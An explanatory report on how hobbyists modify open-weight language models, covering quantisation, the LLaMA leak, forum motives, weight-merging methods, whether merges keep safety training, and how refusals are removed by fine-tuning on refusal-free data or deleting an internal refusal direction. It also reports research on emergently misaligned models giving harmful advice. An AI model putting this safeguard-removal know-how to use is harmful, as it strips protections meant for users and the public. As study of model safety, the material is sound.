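# How hobbyists modify open-weight AI models: tools, norms and the spread of techniques

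## Who modifies open-weight models, and why?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone may download. The weights are numbers set during training, billions of them in a modern language model, and together they determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's knowledge, or alter it. Since early 2023, thousands of amateurs have altered published models. They train them a little further, blend several into one, remove a model's tendency to decline requests, and upload the results for others to use. Hobbyists modify image generators in much the same way, but most of the published measurements concern language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and most of those measurements come from a single website, Hugging Face.

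"Open-weight" is a looser standard than "open source", because a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data and code private. This has become common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that in 2025 downloads of models with undisclosed training data overtook downloads of fully open ones for the first time. The missing data and code matter little to most hobbyists, since nobody at home could afford to repeat the original training.

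### Weights, refusals and quantisation

A language model calculates how likely each possible next token (a fragment of a word) is to follow a given text. Training adjusts the model's weights over trillions of tokens until those calculations match real writing well. Only organisations with data centres can do this at full scale. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical questions, Dutch conversations or horror stories. It shifts the model towards that material, and individuals can often afford it.

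Refusals come from fine-tuning too. After its first training, a model mostly continues whatever text it receives, including text that asks for something dangerous. Developers then add safety training, rewarding the model for declining requests they consider harmful. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report from the US broadcaster NPR, describes large workforces teaching models when to decline, though some harmful requests still get through and users complain that models turn down innocent ones. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch what people ask and close accounts. When people download the weights and run the model themselves, only the safety training remains, and they can undo it by changing the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sums up several years of experiments by calling such safety behaviour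 shallow and cheap to reverse. Hobbyists call a model with its refusals removed "uncensored", and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original repositories of them.

None of this would be practical at home without quantisation, which means storing each weight at lower numerical precision. Developers commonly store a weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, more memory than most ordinary graphics cards have. At 4 bits per weight, the same model needs about 3.5 gigabytes but loses some accuracy. Real files are slightly larger because they also hold scaling factors for converting the stored numbers back into approximate weights. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, gives 4 gigabytes for a 7-billion-weight model and just under 8 for one with 13 billion. He reckoned that models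 of GPT-3's class usually needed several data-centre processors at more than $8,000 each.

Most of the files are on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, or website that hosts models for download. Each model has a repository, a page with the files and usually a model card describing them. Hugging Face began hosting models in 2019 and held more than two million by late 2025. Longpre and colleagues attribute 38.7% of all downloads to models from developers with no known affiliation, after discounting downloads of models more than a year old, which are often automatic. That figure includes image and other models as well as language models. Many of the busiest accounts don't train large models themselves. In the year to August 2025, the most downloaded developer of new models was lmstudio-community, an account tied to a desktop program for running models at home. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared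 with 9.6% for the Chinese company DeepSeek, and mainly repackages other people's models in quantised form.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta offered it case by case to approved researchers, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the model on the anonymous forum 4chan. A torrent lets people copy files directly from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the post to 3 March, while Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts it on the Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA was the most powerful language model yet available to the public.

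Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice for *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also appears to have sent takedown requests, since a repository with the weights went offline on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. By then copies had spread across several AI communities.

People who had the files still needed Nvidia graphics hardware to run them with Meta's own code. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that ran a 4-bit version of LLaMA on a MacBook. He wrote in his notes that he had made it in an evening and that it might not work correctly. But Willison had the 7-billion-weight model running on his laptop that night and the 13-billion one the next morning. On 12 March another programmer ran the smaller model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer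 the size of a credit card, at a token every ten seconds or so. On 13 March, about ten days after the torrent appeared, someone else ran it on a phone, though at 26 seconds a token it was nearly useless. Willison (2026) credits llama.cpp with starting the local-model movement. The llama.cpp team joined Hugging Face in February 2026.

Early modifiers had few refusals to remove. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that LLaMA refused too little in a June 2023 letter to Meta, which Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023). They wrote that LLaMA produced a note in which a scammer poses as someone's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT had declined to write. Refusals came to open-weight models with the fine-tuned chat versions that followed.

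### Where hobbyists meet

The largest open conversation takes place on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum whose members run and adapt models on their own machines. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) counts 61,408 commenters in the forum's first two years or so. Despite the name, members now discuss any model that will run locally. They announce releases, compare quantised versions, help each other with installation and point out flaws in published test scores. They also often improve on one another's unfinished projects. Professionals read the forum too. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, wrote in 2023 that he trusted more or less only two evaluations of language models, one of which was the r/LocalLLaMA comments section.

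People share the models themselves on Hugging Face. Its repositories also have discussion pages, where users ask a producer for, say, a smaller version of a model. The software is mostly on GitHub.

Researchers have written far less about Discord, a chat service whose servers outsiders cannot easily search. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, used conversations on the Discord server of Muah.AI, a commercial role-play service, to work out that the service was running two community-made uncensored models under its own names. The people in those conversations were the company's users, who may or may not modify models themselves, so the study is weak evidence about the servers where producers discuss their work.

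Role-players and fiction writers are a distinct group that predates the LLaMA leak. In online games such as AI Dungeon, a player types actions and a language model narrates the result. *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) describes KoboldAI, a free program for running such games on one's own machine. The same survey illustrates why these users grow impatient with safety training. In a tool for Dungeons & Dragons, a model that its developer had trained to avoid racial bias sometimes would not describe the races of fantasy creatures. Demand for this sort of writing extends well beyond hobbyists. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) classed about half of the fiction prompts from general chatbot users as fan fiction and over a quarter as sexually explicit, and both shares are probably underestimates.

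The original torrent appeared in a standing thread about AI chatbots on 4chan's technology board. The site also hosts a community that makes and trades image models for producing sexual pictures of real people, which is discussed below in relation to deletion.

### What members of r/LocalLLaMA say they want

The study by Lee and colleagues is the main evidence on motives. They collected posts and comments from 10 March 2023, the day llama.cpp was released, to 30 January 2025. After discarding bots, one-word replies and user-deleted content, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. Software sorted the posts into 56 topics. The team kept the 23 topics relevant to its questions, added some posts that fitted no topic, and chose from the most-commented threads.

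The team read only a small portion closely. The paper gives its size as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one passage and as 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another. (The lower comment figure may cover only the comments that received a code.) One author did all the coding and discussed it with the others in regular meetings, but without a second coder there is no way to tell how differently another reader would have sorted the comments. Reddit's users skew young and male, and almost nobody on r/LocalLLaMA fills in a profile label, so the team could say little about who was posting.

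The codebook gives these counts for the themes closest to motive:

| Theme | Times coded |
|---|---|
| Tinkering, learning and building tools | 284 |
| Cost | 144 |
| Privacy | 129 |
| Role-play | 42 |
| Censorship | 34 |
| Independence from vendors | 28 |
| Reliability and transparency | 28 |
| Offline use | 18 |

The table supports the conclusion that much of the discussion on the forum has nothing to do with getting round safety training. It doesn't show that hardly anyone cares about refusals, because the team sampled only one of the 363 posts in the "story writing models" topic, so the people most likely to mention erotica or horror had little chance to appear. The cost and privacy totals also include comments arguing that local models are not worth the trouble.

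For many, privacy meant keeping code or client data away from a company. One member used a model in therapy sessions and could not send patients' words to an outside server. Members also complained about the reliability of commercial services, which change models without notice. They described updates that broke their working routines and identical prompts that gave wildly different answers. Members valued cheap experimentation too, since a person who already owns the hardware pays only for power. One put the cost of processing 8 billion tokens at home at $20 of electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another offered a tool that they said would bring the cost of a fine-tuning run to under fifty cents. Some were preparing for the job market, including a software developer who wanted to understand the technology before it threatened software developers' jobs.

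Another reason is to stop models refusing requests. Members called commercial safety filters "paternalistic", and one compared a filtered model to a knife too dull to cut. Some believed that training a model to avoid sexual content makes it reason worse, but the forum comments are not evidence for or against this. Members used uncensored models for horror fiction and for erotic role-play, in which user and model write a sexual scene together. Of the 42 role-play codes, 24 marked approval and only two concerned risk to the user. One woman said she preferred erotic role-play with a model to pornography, which she found short on emotion and made for men. Those who disliked it mostly complained about quality. One, who had long role-played with human partners, said the model's lack of understanding spoiled the immersion.

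People are put off mainly by the work involved. Members complained of scattered repositories and long installations, and one gave up on a popular program when it required typing commands into a terminal. They also found open-weight models weaker overall than the best commercial ones, and poor in smaller languages such as Finnish. Running a model locally may not save money either. One member estimated that a new Apple laptop would have to run a small model at full capacity for six years before it paid for itself compared with OpenAI's prices.

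Those data stop in January 2025, and this field changes quickly. More recent personal accounts suggest that the motives have lasted while the case for home hardware has weakened. Lewis (2026), in *My local model setup on an M4 Pro Mac mini*, still lists silent model changes, privacy and offline use, and adds a newer fear that a government might restrict a model he depends on. Hegghammer (2026), an academic who works with jihadi propaganda, wanted to process it safely. He spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards in 2024, and in *Are local LLMs worth it?* he judges the effort "a bit of a failure". The best model his cards can run at a decent speed beats any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and could handle perhaps 70% of the tasks he gives to AI agents, but he cannot tell in advance which 70%. He estimates that much larger open-weight models are only three to six months behind the leading commercial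 ones, but running one at home would require £30,000 to £40,000 of equipment. He instead rents access to one from a data centre for a tenth to a twentieth of what the leading companies charge. These are only two enthusiasts' accounts, but if Hegghammer's experience is common, the strongest open-weight models are becoming too expensive to run at home while remaining affordable to rent.

### Misuse, and whether release can be undone

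Lee and colleagues report that the members in their sample saw little risk in letting people fine-tune models freely. Members argued that bad actors will always exist, with or without a given model. Many suspected that companies invoke safety to win rules that would shut out competitors. Members also predicted that if Hugging Face and GitHub stopped carrying models, a black market with worse security would develop. The codebook, however, lists equal numbers of comments, 14 each, rating risk as high and as low. But its example of high perceived risk concerns companies that sell artificial companions, not criminals with modified models.

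Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a widely used program that removes refusals automatically, makes a more political case. He told NPR, in the report carried by WYSU, that AI models are tools much like search engines and that a very small group of companies now decides what is acceptable. Keeping unrestricted models for the powerful, he said, "will lock in power structures forever". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), an academic paper, makes a related argument that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. It acknowledges that fine-tuning can remove a model's guardrails with very little computing power, and it proposes several other layers of protection.

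The opposing view is based on the fact that nobody can recall a published model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, credits open-weight models with helping research and innovation, but notes that their release is irreversible and their safeguards are easier to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their misuse as a shared international problem for the same reason. A company can patch a flaw in its own chatbot overnight, but once people have downloaded a model's weights, each owner has to choose to fix their copy.

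Evidence from 4chan supports this, at least for image models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) traced the sexual image models that the forum's users shared and found 98.7% of them on one public archive of models removed from other sites. Of the models on that archive, 63% had disappeared at least once from the hub that first hosted them but remained available. The finding also partly supports the members' prediction about black markets, since removal pushed the files to a less accountable host.

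The two sides largely agree that release is permanent, and some r/LocalLLaMA members count this as an advantage because it makes later legislation pointless. The two sides disagree about how much a freely modifiable model adds to what a malicious person could already do. The reply that bad actors will always exist doesn't answer this question, because it concerns how many such people there are rather than what each of them can accomplish. The case for caution also has a gap. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which stresses that open weights come with "no undo button", concedes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse, but asks readers not to mistake that for proof of safety. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, took a middle position in 2024. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, it found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting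 open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and to act as their capabilities grew.

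## What does merging do to a model, and who developed it?

Merging combines the weights or layers of two or more models without further training. A hobbyist might merge a model that writes good code with one that chats well, in the hope of getting one that does both. The merged model usually takes no more computing power to run than one of the originals, and its maker doesn't need the originals' training data. Arcee AI's *mergekit*, the most popular merging program, needs only an ordinary processor, though a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory speeds it up.

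### Averaging, and why it needs a shared ancestor

The simplest merge is an average. The program takes the first weight of model A and the first weight of model B, adds them and halves the sum, then does the same for billions of other weights. Someone who wants the merged model to be more like A can give A's weights a larger share of the average.

As a simplified example, suppose a base model has only three weights, (1.0, 2.0, -1.0). One hobbyist fine-tunes it into model A, with weights (1.4, 2.0, -1.2), and another fine-tunes it into model B, with weights (0.8, 2.6, -1.2). Averaging the weights of A and B gives a merged model with weights (1.1, 2.3, -1.2).

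Averaging makes sense here only because A and B come from the same base. A neural network's layers are made of units, each of which calculates a number from the outputs of the layer before. The order of the units within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change how the model behaves. A layer with n units therefore has n! equivalent orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for just 10 units. Two models trained separately from scratch will almost certainly end up with different orderings, so a weight in one is unrelated to the weight in the same position in the other, and averaging them usually ruins what both models learned. Fine-tuned copies of one base keep its ordering, so their weights still correspond.

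The distance between the models' weights also matters. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey from the Chinese company Tencent, call a shared starting point the most important factor in whether models merge well. Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of its error, and fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, so copies fine-tuned from the same model tend to stay in the same low-loss region (a "basin"). The average of two such copies is then likely to have low loss too. Song and Zheng give a bound under which its loss exceeds the mean loss of the two parents by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance therefore cuts the maximum excess to a quarter.

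Researchers have also worked on merging models without a common ancestor, for instance by reordering one model's units to match the other's. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) reported that these techniques were not yet as widely adopted or as successful as merging related models.

Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, is a variation on averaging. It treats a model's weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. Averaging two arrows of equal length that point in different directions gives a shorter arrow, because the parts that differ partly cancel. SLERP preserves the length by following an arc between the arrows instead of a straight line. For A and B, the halfway point is about (1.11, 2.32, -1.21), close to the plain average because the two arrows are only about 16 degrees apart. Goddard and colleagues say that models along the arc often have lower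 loss than models along the straight line. Basic SLERP merges only two models at a time.

### Task vectors, TIES and DARE

Later methods combine the changes that fine-tuning made to each model. A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights. In the example, A's task vector is (0.4, 0, -0.2) and B's is (-0.2, 0.6, -0.2). Task arithmetic multiplies the task vectors by a chosen scale and adds them to the base. With two models, a scale of one half gives the same result as averaging their weights, while a scale of one adds each model's full change.

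TIES ("trim, elect sign and merge") deals with conflicting changes. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *TIES-Merging* that averaging loses information when one model raises a weight that another lowers, or when one changes a weight substantially and the other barely changes it. TIES first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the upward and downward changes separately and picks the direction with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes in that direction and adds the result to the base model.

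| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | -1.0 |
| Change in A | +0.4 | 0 | -0.2 |
| Change in B | -0.2 | +0.6 | -0.2 |
| Plain average | 1.1 | 2.3 | -1.2 |
| Task arithmetic, full scale | 1.2 | 2.6 | -1.4 |
| TIES, no trimming, full scale | 1.4 | 2.6 | -1.2 |

Model A raised weight 1 by 0.4, and model B lowered it by 0.2. Averaging leaves a change of only +0.1, which loses most of A's change and moves the weight in the opposite direction from B's. TIES chooses the upward direction because 0.4 is larger than 0.2, so it drops B's change and gives 1.4. Only B changed weight 2, raising it by 0.6. Averaging counts A's zero and halves B's change to 0.3, whereas TIES ignores the zero and keeps all 0.6, giving 2.6. Both models lowered weight 3 by 0.2, so averaging and TIES both give -1.2. Task arithmetic at full scale subtracts 0.2 twice and overshoots to -1.4.

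Yadav and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model did about as well after they trimmed all but the largest 20% of its changes. Merging reduced performance more. They merged versions of T5-large, an older Google language model, that had each been fine-tuned on one task. Plain averaging scored 59.6, and TIES scored 76.9 after some tuning of its settings. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1, so anyone with the data and computing power to train that way would have got better results than by merging.

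DARE, short for "drop and rescale", randomly drops some of the changes and scales up the rest. If it drops half of them, it doubles those that remain. A's task vector might randomly become (0.8, 0, 0) or (0, 0, -0.4). Three weights are too few for the gains and losses to balance, but across billions they roughly do, and the parents' surviving changes collide less often. People can then add up the thinned task vectors or apply the TIES vote to them.

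More elaborate merging methods don't always score higher. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model built on Llama 2, with the chat version of Llama 2. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Meditron had scored 33.1 and the chat model 46.4. Plain averaging scored 48.4 and SLERP 48.0, but TIES scored 45.0 and DARE with TIES only 41.2. Goddard and colleagues write that every merge beat Meditron on the medical tests, but their results show DARE with TIES scoring 36.4 on US medical licensing questions against Meditron's 38.4. This comparison covers one pair of models, and TIES was designed mainly for combining larger numbers of them.

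### Stacking layers

Hobbyists also build models by stacking layers, which they call "frankenmerging". The maker copies runs of layers from two or more models and places them in sequence, without averaging any weights, so the result is larger than any of its parents. The best-known example is Goliath 120B, which OpenRouter's *Goliath 120B* (2023) lists as released on 10 November 2023. In *Goliath 120B*, its maker, alpindale, describes alternating between two fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B, Xwin and Euryale. The model starts with Xwin's first 16 layers, goes back to take Euryale's layers from about the ninth to the twenty-fourth, returns to Xwin, and keeps alternating to the end. By the layer ranges on the model card, two 80-layer models became one with 137 layers and 118 billion weights.

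Surprisingly, stacked models still work, probably because each layer makes a modest adjustment to a running internal representation, so a similar layer can often adjust it again without ruining it. Every extra layer adds to the memory and time needed to run the model. There is also little evidence that Goliath improved on its parents, and the benchmark section of its model card still lists results as coming "soon".

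### From weight averaging to mergekit

Academics had the basic idea long before there were language models to merge. In an article for the newsletter Interconnects from around January 2024, Jacob Morrison of the research institute AI2 and a co-author trace it to a 1988 statistics paper. In 2018, researchers showed that averaging snapshots from a single training run made neural networks more robust. "Model soups", published in 2022, applied averaging to several fine-tuned versions of one model, and task arithmetic appeared the same year.

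Amateurs began by merging image generators. By September 2022 people were blending versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to get the style they wanted, most often anime. Morrison and his co-author quote a Reddit user who said early merges gave artistic results that neither parent model could produce, but that 90% of the later ones were indistinguishable. Someone in the same discussion explained the large number of merges by saying, "People do model merges because it's easy."

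Language-model hobbyists followed in 2023 and added ideas of their own. MythoMax, which Featherless' *MythoMax L2 13b* (2023) dates to 10 August, became one of the best-known models for role-play. Gryphe's model card, also titled *MythoMax L2 13b*, describes the merge as combining a model thought to be good at understanding with one good at writing. Each layer of a model contains several blocks of weights, called tensors, and Gryphe gave each of the 363 tensors its own mixing ratio, on the theory that different tensors do different jobs. Gryphe wrote that the result confirmed the theory but reported no measurements. On mergekit's original project page, Arcee AI credits an earlier script by Gryphe as the inspiration for the tool's option to vary the mixing ratio gradually from layer to layer.

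Charles Goddard, a former NASA and Apple engineer, wrote mergekit. MacCarthy (2024), in *Arcee AI + mergekit*, recounts that when Goddard read the research on merging, he found the code was not readily available. His program collected many of the published methods, along with layer stacking. It loads only the weights it needs for each operation, so a laptop can merge models far larger than its memory. Users describe a merge in a short text file, which one person can post and another can edit and run again. The program also drafts a model card. Goddard and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people had used it to merge thousands of models, and some of those merges reached the top of public leaderboards, though a high rank was not always good evidence of quality.

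In January 2024, Goddard and mergekit joined Arcee, a US company that builds specialised language models for businesses. McQuade and Goddard (2024) promised in *Arcee AI and mergekit unite* that all of mergekit's functionality would remain open source. The company did not fully keep this promise. It developed newer techniques in a private version, including Arcee Fusion, which it used for its Supernova, Medius and Virtuoso models. In February 2025 it made Fusion public but moved mergekit to a more restrictive licence that required large companies to negotiate commercial terms. Goddard and Atkins (2025) argued in *Meet MergeKit v0.1* that unrestricted use by big firms could jeopardise further development, and said nothing would change for most users. But developers disliked having to work out whether the restrictions applied to them. The company went back to a standard open-source licence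 on 31 October 2025, as Atkins (2025) announced in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*.

### Automated merging and company models

Hobbyists had mostly chosen which models to merge, and in what ratios, by trial and error. In March 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI automated the process. Its method generates many candidate merges, tests the resulting models, and makes new candidates from the best performers. It can vary both the mixing ratios and the path that data takes through the original models' layers.

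*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) reports a merge of one Japanese model and two that specialised in mathematics, each with 7 billion weights. The merged model averaged 70.5 on nine Japanese tests, while its parents averaged about 66, 60 and 57. Llama 2 70B, with ten times as many weights, averaged about 64. A larger model made only by searching for a path through the layers averaged 53.2, so the gain came from mixing the weights.

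The Sakana result raises the question of whether merging can create an ability that no parent had. Arcee's project page lists new capabilities among the reasons to merge. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, found a case where merging failed to produce one. They worked with adapters, small sets of weight changes stored separately and added to a base model, that let a model answer questions about another model's internal activity. One adapter was trained on classification and another on questions about hidden instructions. A third was trained on both kinds of data. Without being trained to do so, it could also extract a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal, with 23.7% accuracy. Neither single-task adapter got above 9.5%, and no merge of the two got above 12.6%.

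The reason is that between 63% and 70% of the joint adapter's changes, measured by squared size, lay outside anything a weighted combination of the two parents could produce. In Sakana's merge, by contrast, each parent model supplied a substantial part of the skills the merged model needed, Japanese from one and mathematics from the others. Merging seems good at combining existing skills but much less reliable as a substitute for training them jointly.

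Companies other than Arcee and Sakana have used related techniques. Goddard and colleagues report that layer stacking was the first step in making SOLAR-10.7B and Yi-9B, though this doesn't establish that the companies got the idea from hobbyists. By March 2026, Song and Zheng were calling merging a mainstream part of language-model development. Their evidence is public methods, toolkits and leaderboard results, which are better evidence about researchers and hobbyists than about how the largest laboratories build their products.

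### Does a merge keep its parents' safety training?

If safety training is a change to the weights, merging can preserve it, weaken it or pass it on to a model that lacked it. The easiest case is when every parent model has it. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that merges of safety-trained Llama 2 models still refused almost all plainly harmful requests.

Some researchers merge models to improve safety. Fine-tuning a model on a harmless specialist subject often weakens its refusals, and blending in weights from a safer model can restore them. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues mixed the changes from specialist training with those from safety training, and got specialist models that were safer and still useful. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) merged only selected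 layers from a safety-trained model.

However, merging restores safety unevenly. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes blending a fine-tuned model with its version from before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had increased harmful answers in every category tested, with fraud and deception among the worst. Merging often restored safety while keeping the new skill. Plain averaging worked best on a Llama model but not on a Qwen one, and some categories of harm didn't improve at all.

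Merging can also mix a chat model with the base model it came from. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured the effects in a Gemma and a Qwen model. As the share of the base model rose, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, since anyone can already download the base model. This is only partly convincing, because a base model mostly continues text, while a blend might follow instructions nearly as well as the chat model and refuse less. Someone seeking help with a crime would probably find the blend more useful than the base model, even if it contained no more hazardous knowledge.

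In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that merging a misaligned model, one that behaves in harmful ways its users didn't ask for, with well-behaved models could make the result less safe. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) suggests one reason why a single parent model can dominate. The study merged a model trained to refuse everything with one trained on a classification task. Every merge inherited the refusals and largely lost the ability to classify, because the changes behind the refusals were four to five times larger in each layer and outweighed the others. A harmful behaviour with equally large changes might prevail in the same way.

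Zhou and Rodolà give the most detailed account of how misalignment carries over in a merge. They used adapters that other researchers had trained on bad medical advice or reckless financial advice. Models with these adapters give harmful answers to questions on the adapter's subject and also to unrelated questions about boredom or dinner parties, a side effect called emergent misalignment. The two kinds of adapter differed in subject but shared the same broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà merged them with each other, then merged one with a harmless adapter scaled to the same size.

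| Base model and merge partner | Broad misalignment kept, partner at 10% | At 20% | At 40% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 5% | 0% |

For the misaligned partners, 100% would mean that the merge inherited misalignment exactly in proportion to each parent's share. The merge kept nearly all of the misalignment when both parents had it, but an equal mix with a harmless parent removed almost all of it. This could be consistent with the 2024 result, since a misaligned parent with larger changes or a larger share could still dominate. Zhou and Rodolà matched the adapters' sizes in this comparison. When they didn't, one strongly aligned adapter removed the misalignment at a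 share of only 10%.

Mixing in a harmless adapter usually reduced a model's broad misalignment more than its narrow harmful behaviour. With 40% of a harmless adapter mixed in, the Qwen medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four adapters and seven mixing shares, the narrow behaviour outlasted the broad one by a statistically clear margin in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. A merged model could therefore pass a test of general questions and still give dangerous answers about medicine. Knowing which models and adapters were merged would help testers choose better questions, but makers don't always list them.

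The merging method also matters. When a harmless adapter made up 10% of the merge, plain averaging left 85% of the Qwen medical model's broad misalignment, while TIES left 48%. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour, so it seems to remove more of everything the medical adapter had learned, without singling out what is dangerous.

An AI model judged the answers in these experiments. It agreed with a human reader on 90% of a 62-answer sample, though only one reader checked them. The larger uncertainty is how far the results apply to hobbyists' merges. Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, while mergekit users often merge whole models. The misaligned models they used were also research models that volunteer bad advice, whereas an uncensored model typically answers what it is asked. When an uncensored model is merged with one that still refuses some requests, its lack of refusals may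 carry over to a different degree than the bad advice did.

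## How can refusals be removed or behaviour steered without full retraining?

Merging can pass on a lack of refusals, but somebody has to remove the refusals first. Hobbyists mostly do this by fine-tuning a model on conversations that contain no refusals, or by editing its weights to delete an internal direction linked to refusing, a technique they call abliteration. Steering is closely related to abliteration, but it changes a model's behaviour while it runs, without editing its weights.

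### Why refusals are fragile

Safety training changes what a model tends to do more than what it can do. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes earlier research in which a common form of safety training taught a model to bypass its capacity for toxic writing without removing it. Another study cited in the paper found that about 3% of a model's weights were critical to safety, and that these were largely separate from the weights behind useful skills.

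Refusing also seems to be distinct from recognising harm. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent a request's harmfulness and their refusal of it along separate internal directions. When a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) suppressed the refusal, the model could still represent the request as harmful. Removing refusals therefore doesn't require erasing anything the model has learned about harm.

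Much of the effect of safety training is on the first few words of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with versions that had no safety training, using KL divergence to measure how far apart their output probabilities were at each token. The models differed mostly in the opening tokens. Making a model without safety training more likely to open with a stock refusal was enough to bring its safety close to that of a trained one. A reply that starts "I'm sorry, but" nearly always continues as a refusal, but safety training does little to stop a harmful reply once it has started some other way. Qi and colleagues called this "shallow" alignment, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as a known feature of current models.

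*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces shallow alignment to the way models learn by predicting one token after another. The training signal is strong at the start of a refusal and weakens as the refusal continues. Roughly speaking, once the model has "I'm sorry, but I can't", the rest is easy to predict, so there is little error left to learn from.

Refusals may also be easier to remove when they begin the same way. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a version of the open model OLMo 2 with about a billion weights. Labunets measured stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which a set of changes is spread. For the opening tokens in a set of training refusals, stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common opening. It is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 4 if four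 openings are equally common, but only 2 if one opening accounts for half the data, however varied the other half is. More varied openings went with a higher stable rank inside the model and with refusals that were harder to remove by deleting one direction. Uniform openings are therefore a plausible explanation of why refusals end up so concentrated, but not an established one, because the study covered only one small model.

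### Fine-tuning on data without refusals

The best-known early uncensored models came from Eric Hartford, who explained his reasons and approach in *Uncensored Models* in May 2023. Most chat models that hobbyists used at the time were base models such as LLaMA, fine-tuned on questions and answers generated by ChatGPT. ChatGPT declined some of the questions, so the new models learned when and how to refuse. Hartford removed as many refusals and biased answers from the training data as he could, then trained the base model on the rest just as the original makers had. Training the version with 7 billion weights took about 26 hours on four data-centre processors.

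Hartford trained a new chat model from a base that refused very little, using training data with the refusals left out, rather than stripping safety training from a finished chat model. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals from a model that already has them. Qi and colleagues connect this weakness with shallow alignment, since the new training has to alter only the first few tokens of a reply. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* includes several variants of fine-tuning, among them training a model to prefer compliant answers and storing the changes in an adapter.

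Hartford conceded that OpenAI's alignment was good for chatbots that serve the general public, but he objected to making it universal. He argued that Christians, Muslims, Democrats and Republicans should each have a model that suited them, that novelists need villains who do terrible things, and that owners should decide what their machines do. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote. He also proposed "composable" alignment, in which people start from a model without refusals and add the values they choose. This is a coherent reason for publishing such a model, but its users don't have to add any values.

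One reader asked Hartford how he could identify biased answers automatically without replacing one bias with another. Refusals are easier to spot because they tend to use stock phrases, but removing them all from the fine-tuning data doesn't guarantee a compliant model. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user complained that a supposedly uncensored model had declined a question about making an illegal drug. The maker replied that "uncensored" meant only that the fine-tuning data contained no refusals, and that the base model had its own biases.

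### The refusal direction

Abliteration came out of research into how models work internally. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer reads and adds to. The small OLMo model that Labunets studied uses 2,048 numbers per token. Each list is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and a direction in that space sometimes corresponds to a recognisable trait, such as the text's mood or language.

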